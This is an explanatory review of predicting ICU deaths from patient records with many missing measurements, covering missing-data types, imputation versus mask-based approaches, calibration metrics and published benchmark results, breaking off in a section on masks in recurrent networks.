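# Predicting hospital deaths from patient records with many missing measurements, without imputation

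## Gaps in intensive care records and how mortality models are judged

An intensive care unit (ICU) treats the sickest patients in a hospital. Its staff and monitors record data such as heart rate, blood pressure, blood test results and drugs given, with the time of every entry, in each patient's electronic health record (EHR). Mortality models, trained on large collections of these records, use the first day or two of a patient's data to estimate the probability that the patient will die. Clinicians could use this estimate to decide whom to watch more closely, but hardly any of the many published ICU prediction models have reached clinical practice, according to *Yet Another ICU Benchmark* (van de Water, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024).

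Prediction is also harder because most of the values a model could use are missing from the records, as nobody measured them.

### From measurements to a mostly empty grid

Measurements arrive at irregular times, while most models require a table with one row per variable and one column per hour. To build the table, researchers reduce each variable's values from one hour to a single number. Reyna, Josef and colleagues (2020), in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data*, took the median when a patient had several heart rate readings in the same hour. An hour with no value for a variable leaves an empty cell.

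Suppose a patient arrives at midnight, and her first 24 hours are recorded in a table with one row per measurement and one column per hour. A monitor records her heart rate every hour, so that row is full. In the third hour, a doctor worried about her circulation orders a test for lactate, which rises in the blood when tissues run short of oxygen. The result is high, at 4.1 mmol/L. The doctor treats her and repeats the test in the fifteenth hour, when her lactate has fallen to 2.2 mmol/L. The lactate row has two values and 22 empty cells, so it is 92% missing.

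Two more rows can describe those gaps. A mask is 1 in each hour with a lactate value and 0 in every other hour. A time gap counts the hours since the last measurement, so if lactate was last measured in the third hour, the gap is 11 in the fourteenth.

No one lost any data here, and the 92% missing rate depends heavily on the width of the columns. With two twelve-hour columns, the same patient's lactate row would be complete, but 24 heart rates would be reduced to two numbers. Because a percentage of missing values means little without the column width, *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Irregularly Sampled Medical Time Series* (Sun, Hong and colleagues, 2020) defines the missing rate at a given sampling rate.

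Real intensive care records, when arranged by hour, are very sparse. The best-documented case is the cohort of the PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2019, a public competition to predict sepsis (organ failure caused by the body's response to infection). *Alert-List Concordance for Evaluating Imputation Strategies in ICU Sepsis Prediction* (Siddappa, Raju and colleagues, 2026), which compares the patients flagged by different models, covers 40,336 patients and 1,552,210 patient-hours from this cohort. On average across 39 variables, 71.9% of values were missing. Of the 26 laboratory variables, 25 were missing from more than 90% of patient-hours, and the other, glucose, was missing from 83%. The median interval between consecutive laboratory measurements was 5 hours, and the longest was 326 hours.

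Much of this missingness would occur even if measurements followed a regular schedule. Reyna and colleagues report that most vital signs in the cohort had hourly values and most laboratory variables had daily ones. If a patient had all eight vital signs recorded every hour and all 26 laboratory tests exactly once a day, 598 of the 816 cells in a 24-hour grid (73%) would be empty. Adding five complete demographic and admission fields, to reach the same 39 variables, would lower the figure to 64%. The actual cohort has a larger share of empty cells. *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes* (2020) reports that lactate was missing in most hourly windows.

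Sun, Hong and colleagues report a missing rate of 23.42% for the 2019 cohort. *A Statistical Approach for Modeling Irregular Multivariate Time Series with Missing Observations* (2026) reports missing rates above 90% for 26 of the cohort's 34 time-varying variables. These figures are hard to reconcile, because those 26 variables alone would bring the average to at least about 69%, so the higher rates are more credible.

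Measurements are also sparse outside sepsis data. In the PhysioNet Challenge 2012 cohort, which does have death as an outcome, the same 2026 paper reports that 22 of 37 variables are missing more than 90% of the time, and even heart rate is missing 23.4% of the time. *T1* (2026) reports that in this cohort vital signs range from 19% to 94% missing, and laboratory tests from 51% to almost 100% for cholesterol.

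### Why a value is missing

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin sorted missing data into three types, according to what the chance of a gap depends on. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* illustrates the types with a weighing scale, and *Incorporating informatively collected laboratory data from EHR in clinical prediction models* (Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, 2024) gives laboratory examples. Here m denotes the pattern of gaps, and the full data x consists of an observed part, x_obs, and a missing part, x_mis.

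Data are missing completely at random when the chance of a gap does not depend on the data, so f(m | x) = f(m). This can happen when a scale's battery runs out or a laboratory backlog delays some samples.

Data are missing at random when the chance of a gap depends only on recorded values: f(m | x) = f(m | x_obs). This can happen when a scale fails more often on soft surfaces and the surface is recorded. Hospital data would be missing at random if, for example, sicker patients had more tests and the recorded variables fully captured how sick they were. The name is confusing because the missing values may differ systematically from the observed ones. But as Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014) stress in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, other observed variables explain the whole difference.

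Data are missing not at random when the chance that a value is missing depends on unseen values, even after accounting for everything observed. This happens, for example, when sicker patients get more tests because of signs that are not in the record.

The way doctors order tests makes this last type likely. The doctor in the example ordered a lactate test because she was worried. If her worry came entirely from the heart rate and blood pressure in the grid, the lactate values would be missing at random. But doctors also look at the patient. They may notice cold, mottled skin or new confusion that is never recorded in the grid, and both tend to accompany a high lactate. The chance of a test then depends on the value it would have shown. The same is true after the fifteenth hour, when the doctor stops testing because she expects a normal result.

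There is strong evidence that sicker patients generate more data. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who received anaesthesia and were graded on the American Society of Anesthesiologists' scale of physical health. Severely ill patients (class 4) had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as healthy patients (class 1), and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. These were not ICU patients, and the ratios may be smaller in an ICU, where everyone is tested more.

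A link between testing and severity does not prove that the data are missing not at random, since Siddappa and colleagues point out that it also fits missing at random. The observed data cannot distinguish the two types, as *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* notes, because that would require the missing values. Most records probably mix the types. *Prediction Pipeline Selection for Incomplete Clinical Data via Missingness Fingerprints* says the mechanism behind missing clinical data is rarely known, and Singh, Sato and Ohkuma (2021), in *On Missingness Features in Machine Learning Models for Critical Care*, add that hospitals routinely run some tests on every patient, regardless of condition.

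The distinction matters because the usual statistical methods for filling gaps assume one of the two milder types. Researchers also tend to test these methods under the mildest type, missing completely at random. *Prediction Pipeline Selection* cites a review of 46 studies of filling gaps in health records, in which researchers simulated this type most often, at 63%.

For prediction, the looser idea of informative missingness is often more useful. It means that the gaps carry information about the outcome, here death. Some authors, including Sun, Engelhard and colleagues, treat it as a synonym for missing not at random, but gaps can also be informative when data are missing at random. For example, if doctors ordered lactate tests strictly by heart rate, the gaps would be missing at random, and a patient with many lactate tests would still be more likely to die.

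### How two kinds of network process the grid

A recurrent neural network works through the grid one column at a time and carries a list of numbers, its hidden state, from each hour to the next. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) is a version with two gates that control how the state changes. Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014), in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling*, set out the step. Let x_t be the column for hour t and h_{t−1} the state from the hour before. The network computes a reset gate r_t and an update gate z_t, each a weighted sum of x_t and h_{t−1} squeezed to lie between 0 and 1. It then forms a candidate state and blends it with the old one:

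h̃_t = tanh(W x_t + U(r_t ⊙ h_{t−1}))

h_t = (1 − z_t) ⊙ h_{t−1} + z_t ⊙ h̃_t

The symbol ⊙ means element-by-element multiplication, and W and U are weights learned in training. A reset gate near 0 removes the past from the candidate. The update gate sets how much of the candidate enters the state. If one element of the old state is 0.8 and its candidate is 0.2, an update gate of 0.1 gives 0.74 and an update gate of 0.9 gives 0.26. If the update gates stay small, a high lactate in hour 3 can still affect the state in hour 24, when a final layer converts the state into a risk of death. Some texts, such as *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), use the opposite convention for the update gate, so a value near 1 keeps the old state. The plain GRU takes one step per column, regardless of the time between columns. GRU-D, the variant in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Multivariate Time Series with Missing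 Values* (2016), includes masks and time gaps in each step's calculation.

A one-dimensional convolutional network (1D-CNN) instead slides short filters along the time axis. *Deep learning for time series classification* (Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues, 2018) gives the simplest case, a filter of length 3 with weights 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, which produces a moving average. A filter with weights −1, 0, 1 would respond to a rise. The weights are learned in training. The same filter passes over every hour, so it responds to a pattern wherever in the stay the pattern occurs. The network adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with 0. A short filter covers only neighbouring hours, so designers may feed its output into a GRU to capture longer trends. *Integrated Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Health Risk Prediction*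 (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) does this to predict mortality, with one filter of length 3 for each variable.

Both networks multiply each cell by a weight, which a computer cannot do with an empty cell. Liu and colleagues illustrate their filter on the sequence 58, 0, 55, where the 0 stands in for a missing value. With weights 2, 1 and −1, the output is 58 × 2 + 0 × 1 − 55 × 1 = 61. If someone had measured 56 in the middle hour, the output would have been 117, so the number used to fill a gap affects the prediction.

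### Three ways to treat an empty cell

One way to handle a missing measurement is to fill it in with an estimate, which is what "imputation" usually means. The estimate may be the variable's average over the training patients, the patient's last recorded value (forward fill), or a separate model's prediction from the other variables.

Another option is to fill every gap with the same fixed placeholder, usually 0. The designer may also add the mask as extra rows, so that the network's input distinguishes placeholders from measurements.

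The remaining option is to create no entry for a missing measurement. *A Survey on Principles, Models and Methods for Learning from Irregularly Sampled Time Series* (Shukla and Marlin, 2020) describes representing a record as a set of triples of time, variable and value. The invented patient's record becomes 26 triples, 24 for heart rate and two for lactate, with none missing. The networks above cannot take such a set directly, so this option needs other designs. Some decision-tree methods also avoid filling in missing values, but they keep the grid. XGBoost, which is widely used, accepts empty cells and learns at each branching point which way to send patients who lack the value.

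The lactate row shows how the treatments differ. The table assumes a training average of 2.0 for the hours before the first test.

| | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Hour 14 | Hour 15 | Hour 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | empty | 4.1 | empty | empty | 2.2 | empty |
| Forward fill | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Zero placeholder | 0 | 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
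| Triples | none | (3, lactate, 4.1) | none | none | (15, lactate, 2.2) | none |

Researchers disagree about whether a placeholder counts as imputation. Liu and colleagues fill gaps with 0, call it a prefilled value, and present their model as one that generates no imputed data. Singh and colleagues also fill gaps with 0 but call this zero imputation. Their term is more accurate when each variable has been rescaled to an average of 0 before training, as is often done, because filling a gap with 0 then fills it with the average.

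Many pipelines also combine ways of handling missing values. Van de Water and colleagues add masks that mark which values were measured, then carry the last measurement forward, and use the training average where no earlier value exists. Comparing "imputation" with "no imputation" therefore requires specifying what each model received in place of missing values and whether it also received the mask.

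### The public databases and the usual task

Nearly all the research uses a handful of public databases. *Blood biomarker trajectories in ICU-directed prediction models* gives the size of MIMIC-III, long the default choice. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) describe its successor in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, and the MIMIC-IV stay count below comes from *M3*. The figures for eICU and the Swiss database HiRID come from *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, and those for AmsterdamUMCdb come from *Association between statin administration and outcome in patients with sepsis*. Singh and colleagues and Reyna and colleagues describe the two PhysioNet cohorts.

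| Database | Source of the patients | Size |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, Boston, 2001–2012 | 53,423 ICU stays |
| MIMIC-IV | the same hospital, from 2008 | 94,458 ICU stays (version 3.0) |
| eICU | 208 US hospitals, 2014–2015 | 200,859 ICU stays |
| HiRID | Bern University Hospital, 2008–2016 | about 33,000 ICU stays |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | Amsterdam University Medical Centers, 2003–2016 | 23,106 admissions |
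| PhysioNet 2012 | MIMIC-II, an earlier release from the Boston hospital | 4,000 patients in each of two public sets |
| PhysioNet 2019 | the Boston hospital and Emory University Hospital | 40,336 public patients |

Four of the seven databases draw wholly or partly on one Boston hospital. This limits their use for external validation, which means testing a model on patients from a hospital or database not used to train it. A model trained on MIMIC-III and tested on PhysioNet 2012 is tested on a different database but the same hospital, and some patients may appear in both. The databases also differ in how often they record data. HiRID stores data every two minutes, while MIMIC-III has hourly vital signs, according to *Chinese experts' consensus on the application of intensive care big data*. The outcome in the 2019 cohort is sepsis, so its results bear on mortality only indirectly.

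The usual task is to predict death using data from the first 24 or 48 hours of the ICU stay. In PhysioNet 2012, the task is to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of data. About 14% of its patients died. Liu and colleagues run their model on MIMIC-III and eICU with 24, 36 and 48 hours of data. Van de Water and colleagues use the first 24 hours to predict death in the ICU, a narrower outcome than death in hospital.

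Exclusion rules also affect the results. Van de Water and colleagues drop stays shorter than 30 hours from the mortality task, because the prediction is trivially easy for a patient who is dead or dying when the 24 hours end. They also drop stays with measurements in fewer than four hourly columns or with more than twelve consecutive hours without a measurement. The last two rules remove the sparsest records, so benchmarks of this kind test models on somewhat fuller data than an ICU would produce in practice.

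### Ranking patients and getting the risk right

A mortality model can be judged on how well it ranks patients by risk of death and how accurate its predicted probabilities are.

The standard measure of how well a model orders patients by risk is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Across all pairs of one patient who died and one who survived, it is the share in which the patient who died has the higher score, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ordering gives 1. The AUPRC (area under the precision-recall curve) focuses on the patients a model would flag. Precision is the share of flagged patients who die, recall is the share of all deaths that the model flags, and the AUPRC averages precision as the threshold falls and recall rises. Its chance level equals the death rate, so an AUPRC of 0.40 is much better in a cohort where 5% die than in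 one where 20% die, and comparing AUPRCs across databases without their death rates is a mistake.

A model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match observed death rates. For example, about 20% of patients given a 20% risk should die. A calibration curve plots predicted risk against the observed death rate in groups of patients, and a well-calibrated model stays on the diagonal. The expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes the plot in one number. It is the average distance between mean predicted risk and observed death rate across bins of predictions, often ten of equal width, weighted by the number of patients in each bin. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted risk and the outcome, which is 1 for death and 0 for survival. Lower values are better for both the ECE and the Brier score.

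Suppose a model sorts 100 patients, 14 of whom die, into three groups.

| Patients | Predicted risk | Deaths | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 1 | 2% |
| 30 | 60% | 3 | 10% |
| 20 | 90% | 10 | 50% |

The model ranks patients well, with an AUROC of 0.85 and an AUPRC of 0.42 against a chance level of 0.14, but its probabilities are far too high. Every group lies far below the diagonal, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.37. The Brier score is 0.233, worse than the 0.120 from predicting 14% for every patient. A doctor who relied on these probabilities would expect 51 deaths instead of 14. Replacing the three predictions with 2%, 10% and 50% keeps the same ordering, so the AUROC and AUPRC do not change, but the ECE falls to 0 and the Brier score to 0.087. Adjusting a trained model's outputs in this way, without retraining it, is called recalibration.

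The invented numbers are plausible. All ten of the sepsis pipelines that Siddappa and colleagues tested had an ECE above 0.37 before recalibration. They then applied Platt scaling, which passes the scores through a fitted S-shaped curve, and the ECE fell below 0.002 for all ten with no change in AUROC. A likely cause of the initial error is that they had given each hour labelled as sepsis 54.5 times the weight of other hours in training. This common remedy for rare outcomes pushes predicted risks upward.

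A low ECE or Brier score can also mislead. After recalibration, no predicted risk in that study exceeded 0.27, so only two or three of the ten bins held any patients and the ECE could detect little error. The Brier scores were about 0.017, but only 1.8% of the hours carried the sepsis label, so predicting 1.8% every time would score 0.0176.

Liu and colleagues also give the rarer outcome more weight in training, and they evaluate their mortality models only with AUROC and AUPRC. Neither measure would change if accurate predicted risks were tripled.

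## The case for filling in missing values before predicting

Filling in missing values first turns an incomplete record into an ordinary table, which almost any model can process. A hospital can then use logistic regression, a GRU or some later method without modifying it to accept missing values. It can also estimate risk for every patient, including one with only 18 of the 19 measurements a model requires. The filled values appear alongside the measured ones, so a clinician who doubts a prediction can check the inputs and find, for example, that the model received a lactate of 4.1 for an hour when nobody took blood.

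Patients who arrive after training also have missing values, so the imputation has to work for them too. *missForestPredict* (Albu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) presents software that stores the fitted imputation model for each variable and applies it to new patients. Many packages cannot do this, as Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2024) point out in *Imputation for prediction*, and the usual workarounds distort results. Some researchers fit the imputer on training and test patients together, which leaks information from the test set. Others fit it separately on each group, so the training and test data are filled in differently.

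### Three ways to fill one lactate row

The patient from the previous section has lactate values of 4.1 in hour 3 and 2.2 in hour 15, and 22 empty cells.

Forward fill, as in the earlier table, repeats each result until the next one and uses the training average of 2.0 before the first test. The method needs no fitting beyond that average and never uses a later measurement, so it can run hour by hour at the bedside. But it gives the patient an unremarkable 2.0 one hour before a doctor finds 4.1, and it still has her at 4.1 in hour 14, when treatment has probably been lowering her lactate for hours. (GRU-D, covered in the next section, lets the old value fade towards the average.)

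Chained equations estimate lactate from the other variables:

1. Fill every gap with a starting value, such as the variable's average.
2. Take one variable, say lactate, and empty its filled cells again. Fit a regression of lactate on all the other variables, using only the rows with a measured lactate.
3. Fill the empty lactate cells from the regression, adding random noise about as large as the regression's typical error.
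4. Move to the next variable, using the new lactate values as inputs, and go round all the variables several times.
5. Repeat everything with fresh random draws to get several complete copies of the table.

Steps 1 to 4 produce one filled table, and step 5 makes the method multiple imputation. Suppose the regression is lactate = 0.5 + 0.025 × heart rate, with a typical error of 0.8, and the patient's heart rate in hour 9 is 100, so her predicted lactate is 3.0. With random errors of +0.6, −0.9 and +0.2, her lactate is 3.6 in one copy of the table, 2.1 in another and 3.2 in the third. If a mortality model returns risks of 24%, 18% and 22% from the three copies, her overall risk is their average, 21%, and their spread shows how much the missing tests affect the prediction.

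Researchers who want a model's coefficients as well as predicted risks combine the m filled copies with Rubin's rule. The pooled coefficient is the average of the coefficients from the copies. Its variance is W + (1 + 1/m)B, where W is the average variance within a copy and B is the variance between copies. A single filled copy gives no estimate of B, so the coefficient looks more certain than it is.

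The simple regression above ignores time, so it fills in a missing value at hour 9 without using the patient's own results from hours 3 and 15. More elaborate versions do group the rows by patient.

BRITS (bidirectional recurrent imputation for time series), which Wei Cao and colleagues published in 2018, estimates missing values from the other variables and the patient's history. At each hour t, a recurrent network estimates the whole column from its hidden state, x̂_t = W h_{t−1} + b. It then keeps the measurements and uses the estimates only for missing values, which gives the completed column m_t ⊙ x_t + (1 − m_t) ⊙ x̂_t, where m_t is the mask. A further layer adjusts each estimate using the other variables in the same hour. The network shrinks its old hidden state according to the time gaps, then updates it from the completed column. A second network does the same from hour 24 back to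 hour 1, and BRITS averages the two sets of estimates.

For hour 9, the forward network might estimate 3.1, because it has already processed the 4.1, and the backward network 2.7, because it has processed the 2.2. The average is 2.9. Training reduces the sum of the gap between estimates and measurements, the disagreement between the two directions, and the error in predicting death. If the forward network estimates 2.6 for hour 15, training also uses the error of 0.4 to adjust the weights that produced the estimates for hours 4 to 14. Because training adjusts the same weights to predict death, BRITS may produce lactate values that help predict death even where other values would be closer to the truth.

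The backward network uses a test from hour 15 to help fill in a missing value at hour 9. This is valid for a prediction made after 24 hours, but an alarm running at hour 9 would not yet have the later test.

In the table, all the estimates except the forward-filled ones are invented.

| | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 9 | Hour 14 | Hour 15 | Hour 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | empty | 4.1 | empty | empty | 2.2 | empty |
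| Forward fill, average as fallback | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Chained equations, copy 1 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Chained equations, copy 2 | 2.8 | 4.1 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| BRITS | 3.7 | 4.1 | 2.9 | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

### Why a crude fill can be enough

Some of these estimates must be wrong, but the prediction can still be good. Le Morvan, Josse and colleagues proved this under fairly general conditions in *What's a good imputation to predict with missing values?* (2021).

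The benchmark is the best possible prediction from an incomplete record, E[Y | x_obs, m], which is the average outcome among patients with the same measured values and the same pattern of missing values. Each pattern can need its own formula, and with the 37 variables of PhysioNet 2012, a single hourly column has 2^37 possible patterns, about 137 billion.

Imputation fills the gaps with some function Φ, and a model is then trained on the result. The theorem is that, for almost every smooth Φ, the best model of the filled data matches the benchmark exactly. A universally consistent learner, which approaches the best possible predictor on any data as the training set grows, will therefore approach the benchmark. The result holds for any number of incomplete variables and every type of missingness, including missing not at random, where the usual justification for chained equations fails. The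 proof is for numerical outcomes, but according to the paper the same argument covers yes-or-no outcomes such as death.

An example with two variables, heart rate and lactate, shows why. Each patient with both measurements is a point on a plane. If every missing lactate is filled in as 2.0, all the patients without a lactate measurement fall on the line where lactate equals 2.0. When lactate is a continuous quantity, almost no measured patient lies exactly on that line, so a flexible model can learn one set of risks for the line and another for the rest of the plane. The value 2.0 then serves as a code for "not measured". Laboratories round their results, so in real records many measured patients would also have a lactate of exactly 2.0, but filling in an unrounded average such as 2.037 restores the distinction.

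The word "almost" is needed because some fills erase the record of which values were missing. Suppose a table has lactate columns for hours 1 and 2, and its designer fills an empty value in either column from the other. A patient with 4.1 measured only in hour 1 and another with 4.1 measured only in hour 2 both become (4.1, 4.1). If doctors test the sickest patients immediately, the two patients have different risks, but no model can distinguish them using only the filled values. This is a special case of a counterexample in the appendix to Le Morvan and colleagues' paper. Filling an empty hour 1 with the average instead avoids the problem, as does adding the mask.

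The guarantee also depends on a flexible model. In earlier work, the same group proved that even when the outcome is a simple linear function of d complete variables, filling gaps with a constant can make the best predictor consist of 2^d linear pieces, which linear regression cannot represent. Because the guarantee is asymptotic, it also doesn't establish how many patients are enough. *R-miss-tastic* (2019), a guide to methods for missing values, recommends average-filling for very large samples but notes that multiple imputation can do better when data are limited.

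A model trained on complete records can fail in a different way when applied to filled ones. Suppose a patient's unmeasured lactate is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and the risk of death is 5% at a lactate of 1, 10% at 3 and 45% at 5. The estimate with the smallest expected squared error is 3, for which the model returns 10%. The patient's true risk is 25%, the average of 5% and 45%. With one missing variable, the shortfall is about half the curvature of the risk function times the variance of the missing value. It disappears if the risk function is a straight line, and it is small if the other variables predict the missing value accurately. Training on filled records removes the error, because the model then learns that patients with a filled 3 die more often than patients with a measured 3.

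That correction makes the learning problem harder, because the best prediction must now jump from 25% to 10% as soon as a patient moves off the line of filled values. Models generally need more data to learn functions with jumps. Le Morvan and colleagues proved that such jumps are unavoidable when some patients have complete records, missing values are filled with their best estimates, and reusing the complete-data model is not already optimal. The mask helps because a network can use it to switch between the two risks.

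In their simulations, with 50 variables, half the values deleted and 100,000 training cases, the difficulty was modest. A neural network given the best possible estimates of the missing values came close to the optimum. Among the methods a practitioner could use, a network that learned the filling and the prediction together was the most accurate in every setting, which supports joint designs like BRITS.

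Le Morvan and Varoquaux then measured how much better imputation improves predictions on real tables. They deleted 20% or 50% of the values completely at random from 19 datasets, none of them ICU records, and filled the gaps by methods ranging from plain averages to random forests. Raising the R² of the filled values by 0.1 typically improved prediction accuracy by 0.01 or less, and by about 0.0025 or less for XGBoost. These results support simple imputation more than imputation in general. When half the values were missing and the model had no mask showing which ones, XGBoost did best with the gaps left empty.

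### Keeping the patients that complete records exclude

The clearest practical argument for imputation comes from *Updating mortality risk estimation in intensive care units* (Bouvarel, Carrat and Lapidus, 2023). The study started from 17,373 patients in MIMIC-III who had stayed at least 48 hours. It divided 36 hours of data into three 12-hour slots and predicted death in the ICU between 12 and 24 hours after the last slot ended.

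When the researchers required a first-slot value for each of 19 predictors, chosen from established severity scores, 4,276 patients (25%) remained. Filling in missing values with chained equations let them keep anyone with at least one of the 19, which raised the number to 10,089. Widening the list to 70 predictors, selected only for availability, raised it to 16,532 (95%). They made ten filled-in copies of each of the two larger cohorts and pooled the results with Rubin's rule.

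The table gives the AUROC of five models. The elastic net is a logistic regression that shrinks its coefficients, and the LSTM is a recurrent network similar to the GRU.

| Model | Complete first slot, 19 predictors (4,276) | Imputed, 19 predictors (10,089) | Imputed, 70 predictors (16,532) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net | 0.785 | 0.753 | 0.777 |
| Fully connected network | 0.634 | 0.586 | 0.542 |
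| 1D-CNN | 0.778 | 0.751 | 0.783 |
| LSTM | 0.773 | 0.764 | 0.775 |
| 1D-CNN with LSTM | 0.770 | 0.772 | 0.779 |

The best AUROC was nearly the same in all three cohorts, and the two imputed cohorts included far more patients. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the models were scored on each cohort's own patients. In the complete-case cohort 18.4% died, against 14.9% and 14.5% in the imputed cohorts, so the patient mix differed and the complete-case patients were probably sicker. A fair test of accuracy would score every model on the same patients.

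The complete-case cohort also contained imputed values. The study required complete data only in the first slot and forward-filled the other two, so it compares forward fill with chained equations. It also appears to have imputed each cohort before splitting it into training and test groups, which would let test patients influence the filling. The gaps were mild. In the 10,089-patient cohort, no predictor was missing at admission for more than about a quarter of patients, because 12-hour slots hide most of the gaps that an hourly grid would show.

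Even so, a model that needs complete data cannot make predictions for three-quarters of these patients, and a hospital must still assess them.

### How accurate the filled values are

A filled record is worth inspecting only if its values are roughly right. Researchers check this by hiding some measurements, filling them in and comparing the results with the originals. Most hide isolated values at random. These are easy to fill in because measurements from neighbouring hours are usually still available. Real gaps are often longer, for instance when a patient leaves the unit for a scan and every monitor stops.

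In *How Deep is your Guess?*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2024) found that all the deep-learning imputers they reviewed had been evaluated by hiding values at random, including those meant for data missing not at random. They tested eight imputers on PhysioNet 2012, where 79.3% of values were already missing. They hid a further 10% as isolated points, runs of consecutive hours, or blocks covering several variables, and measured the mean absolute error on rescaled data.

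Nearly every imputer had the largest errors on values missing in blocks, but some coped much better than others. BRITS's error rose only from 0.297 with isolated missing points to about 0.32 with blocks. CSDI, which starts from random noise and refines it in steps, stayed between 0.25 and 0.28. SAITS, which compares all hours and variables with one another, ranged from 0.24 to 0.31. GRU-D's error rose from 0.45 to 0.65. The paper attributes the steadier results to parts of the network that model both change over time and links between variables.

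Imputers that took longer to train were not consistently more accurate. CSDI took 491 hours to train, BRITS 20 and SAITS about one. In a further experiment that varied how the data were hidden, plain forward fill had an error of about 0.41, lower than GRU-D's in all six set-ups. Changing when and how values were hidden shifted the errors by up to 20%, so small differences between published imputers are weak evidence that one is better.

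Even when researchers hide values in blocks, they can hide only values that someone measured, so they can check imputers only on tests that a doctor thought worth ordering. The patient has no lactate value in hour 20 because her doctor expected a normal result. An imputer that learned from ordered tests will tend to fill such hours with values that are too high, and experiments that hide measured values would not reveal the error.

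The study also did not measure deaths. *Beyond Random Missingness* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2024) did, using the same database, and found that filling in missing values more accurately did not necessarily improve mortality prediction.

### Imputation that allows for its own uncertainty

Ordinary imputation makes an estimated 4.1 look the same as a measured 4.1, even when the evidence for the estimate is weak. Multiple imputation addresses this by filling in several copies of the table with different estimates. Two newer methods attach a measure of uncertainty to each filled value.

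Weatherhead and Goldenberg (2025), in *Impute With Confidence*, use dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network. They leave it on when filling the gaps and run the imputer 16 times. If the 16 estimates for hour 4 are all near 3.9, their standard deviation is small and the value goes into the table. If those for hour 10 range from 1.9 to 4.0, the cell can stay empty. The researchers set the cut-off from the spread of uncertainties in a validation set. The final classifier is a decision-tree method that accepts empty cells and also receives the mask.

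They tested this on MIMIC-IV, eICU and HiRID with two imputers, SAITS and a similar attention-based network. Errors generally rose with the standard deviation, so it is a useful warning sign. The effect on predicting death from the first 24 hours of data was less consistent. In one eICU experiment, filling only the most certain 60% of gaps gave a higher AUPRC than filling none or all of them. In one HiRID experiment, the best share was 20%. Other combinations of database and imputer showed no clear optimum. These scores come from the validation set, so choosing the best share from the same curve overstates the method's benefit. The tests also used only six vital signs, which are the best-recorded variables in an ICU, and no laboratory tests.

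*Compound Density Networks for Risk Prediction using Electronic Health Records* (Liu, Qin and colleagues, 2022) presents CDNet, which keeps every estimate of a missing value but can reduce the influence of doubtful ones. A GRU first summarises the record. A second network converts the summary into a mixture of bell curves for each variable, with a mean μ_k, a variance σ_k² and a weight β_k for each curve, and CDNet fills each gap with a random draw from the mixture. Each filled value gets an unreliability score, σ² = Σ β_k σ_k², while measured values score 0. An attention layer uses these scores to weight the values before the final prediction. All the parts form one network, so the filling and the mortality prediction adapt to each other.

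The score averages the variances of the curves but leaves out the distance between them. If two equally weighted curves are centred on 1.8 and 4.2, each with variance 0.04, the score is 0.04, although the true variance of the mixture is 1.48.

The authors tested CDNet on MIMIC-III and averaged ten runs. The results below use the first 48 hours of data.

| Method | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Average fill, then GRU | 0.682 | 0.231 |
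| Chained equations, then GRU | 0.706 | 0.244 |
| GRU-D | 0.729 | 0.276 |
| BRITS | 0.745 | 0.288 |
| CDNet without the mixture or the weighting | 0.755 | 0.299 |
| CDNet without the weighting | 0.754 | 0.341 |
| CDNet | 0.767 | 0.353 |

The two methods that fill in missing values before predicting came last, which fits the argument for joint training. The authors call the weighting of doubtful values a key factor, but the mixture seems to have contributed more. It raised the AUPRC by 0.042, compared with 0.011 for the weighting, and the weighting's gain is no larger than the reported spread across runs. They did not report calibration, and they gave deaths extra weight in training, which tends to inflate predicted risks.

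Yuxi Liu was the lead author of both CDNet and, in the same year, *Integrated Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks for Health Risk Prediction*, the main paper for the imputation-free approach. In 2024 Liu, Zhang and colleagues returned to imputation in *Multi-Task Deep Neural Networks for Irregularly Sampled Multivariate Clinical Time Series*, using one network that fills in the missing values and passes information to another that predicts death. They report better mortality predictions than GRU-D or BRITS on MIMIC-III and eICU.

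## The case for telling the network what was not measured

An imputer estimates what a lactate test in hour 20 would have shown, but the filled table doesn't show that the doctor chose not to order one. A network that also receives the mask and the time gaps can use that choice as evidence when predicting death.

### Masks in a simple recurrent network

Lipton, Kale and Wetzel (2016) tested this idea in *Modeling Missing Data in Clinical Time Series with RNNs*, using 10,401 stays in the children's ICU at Children's Hospital Los Angeles. They grouped 13 variables by hour to predict which of 128 diagnoses each child had, so their results bear only indirectly on mortality.

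They filled the gaps with 0 or by forward fill, and trained each model with and without the mask. They also trained models on the mask alone, which shows when staff measured each variable but not the results. The table gives the AUROC for logistic regression and for an LSTM, pooled over all patient-diagnosis pairs.

| Input | Logistic regression | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.811 | 0.866 |
| Zeros and mask | 0.814 | 0.873 |
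| Forward fill | 0.820 | 0.860 |
| Forward fill and mask | 0.824 | 0.869 |
| Mask only | 0.793 | 0.841 |

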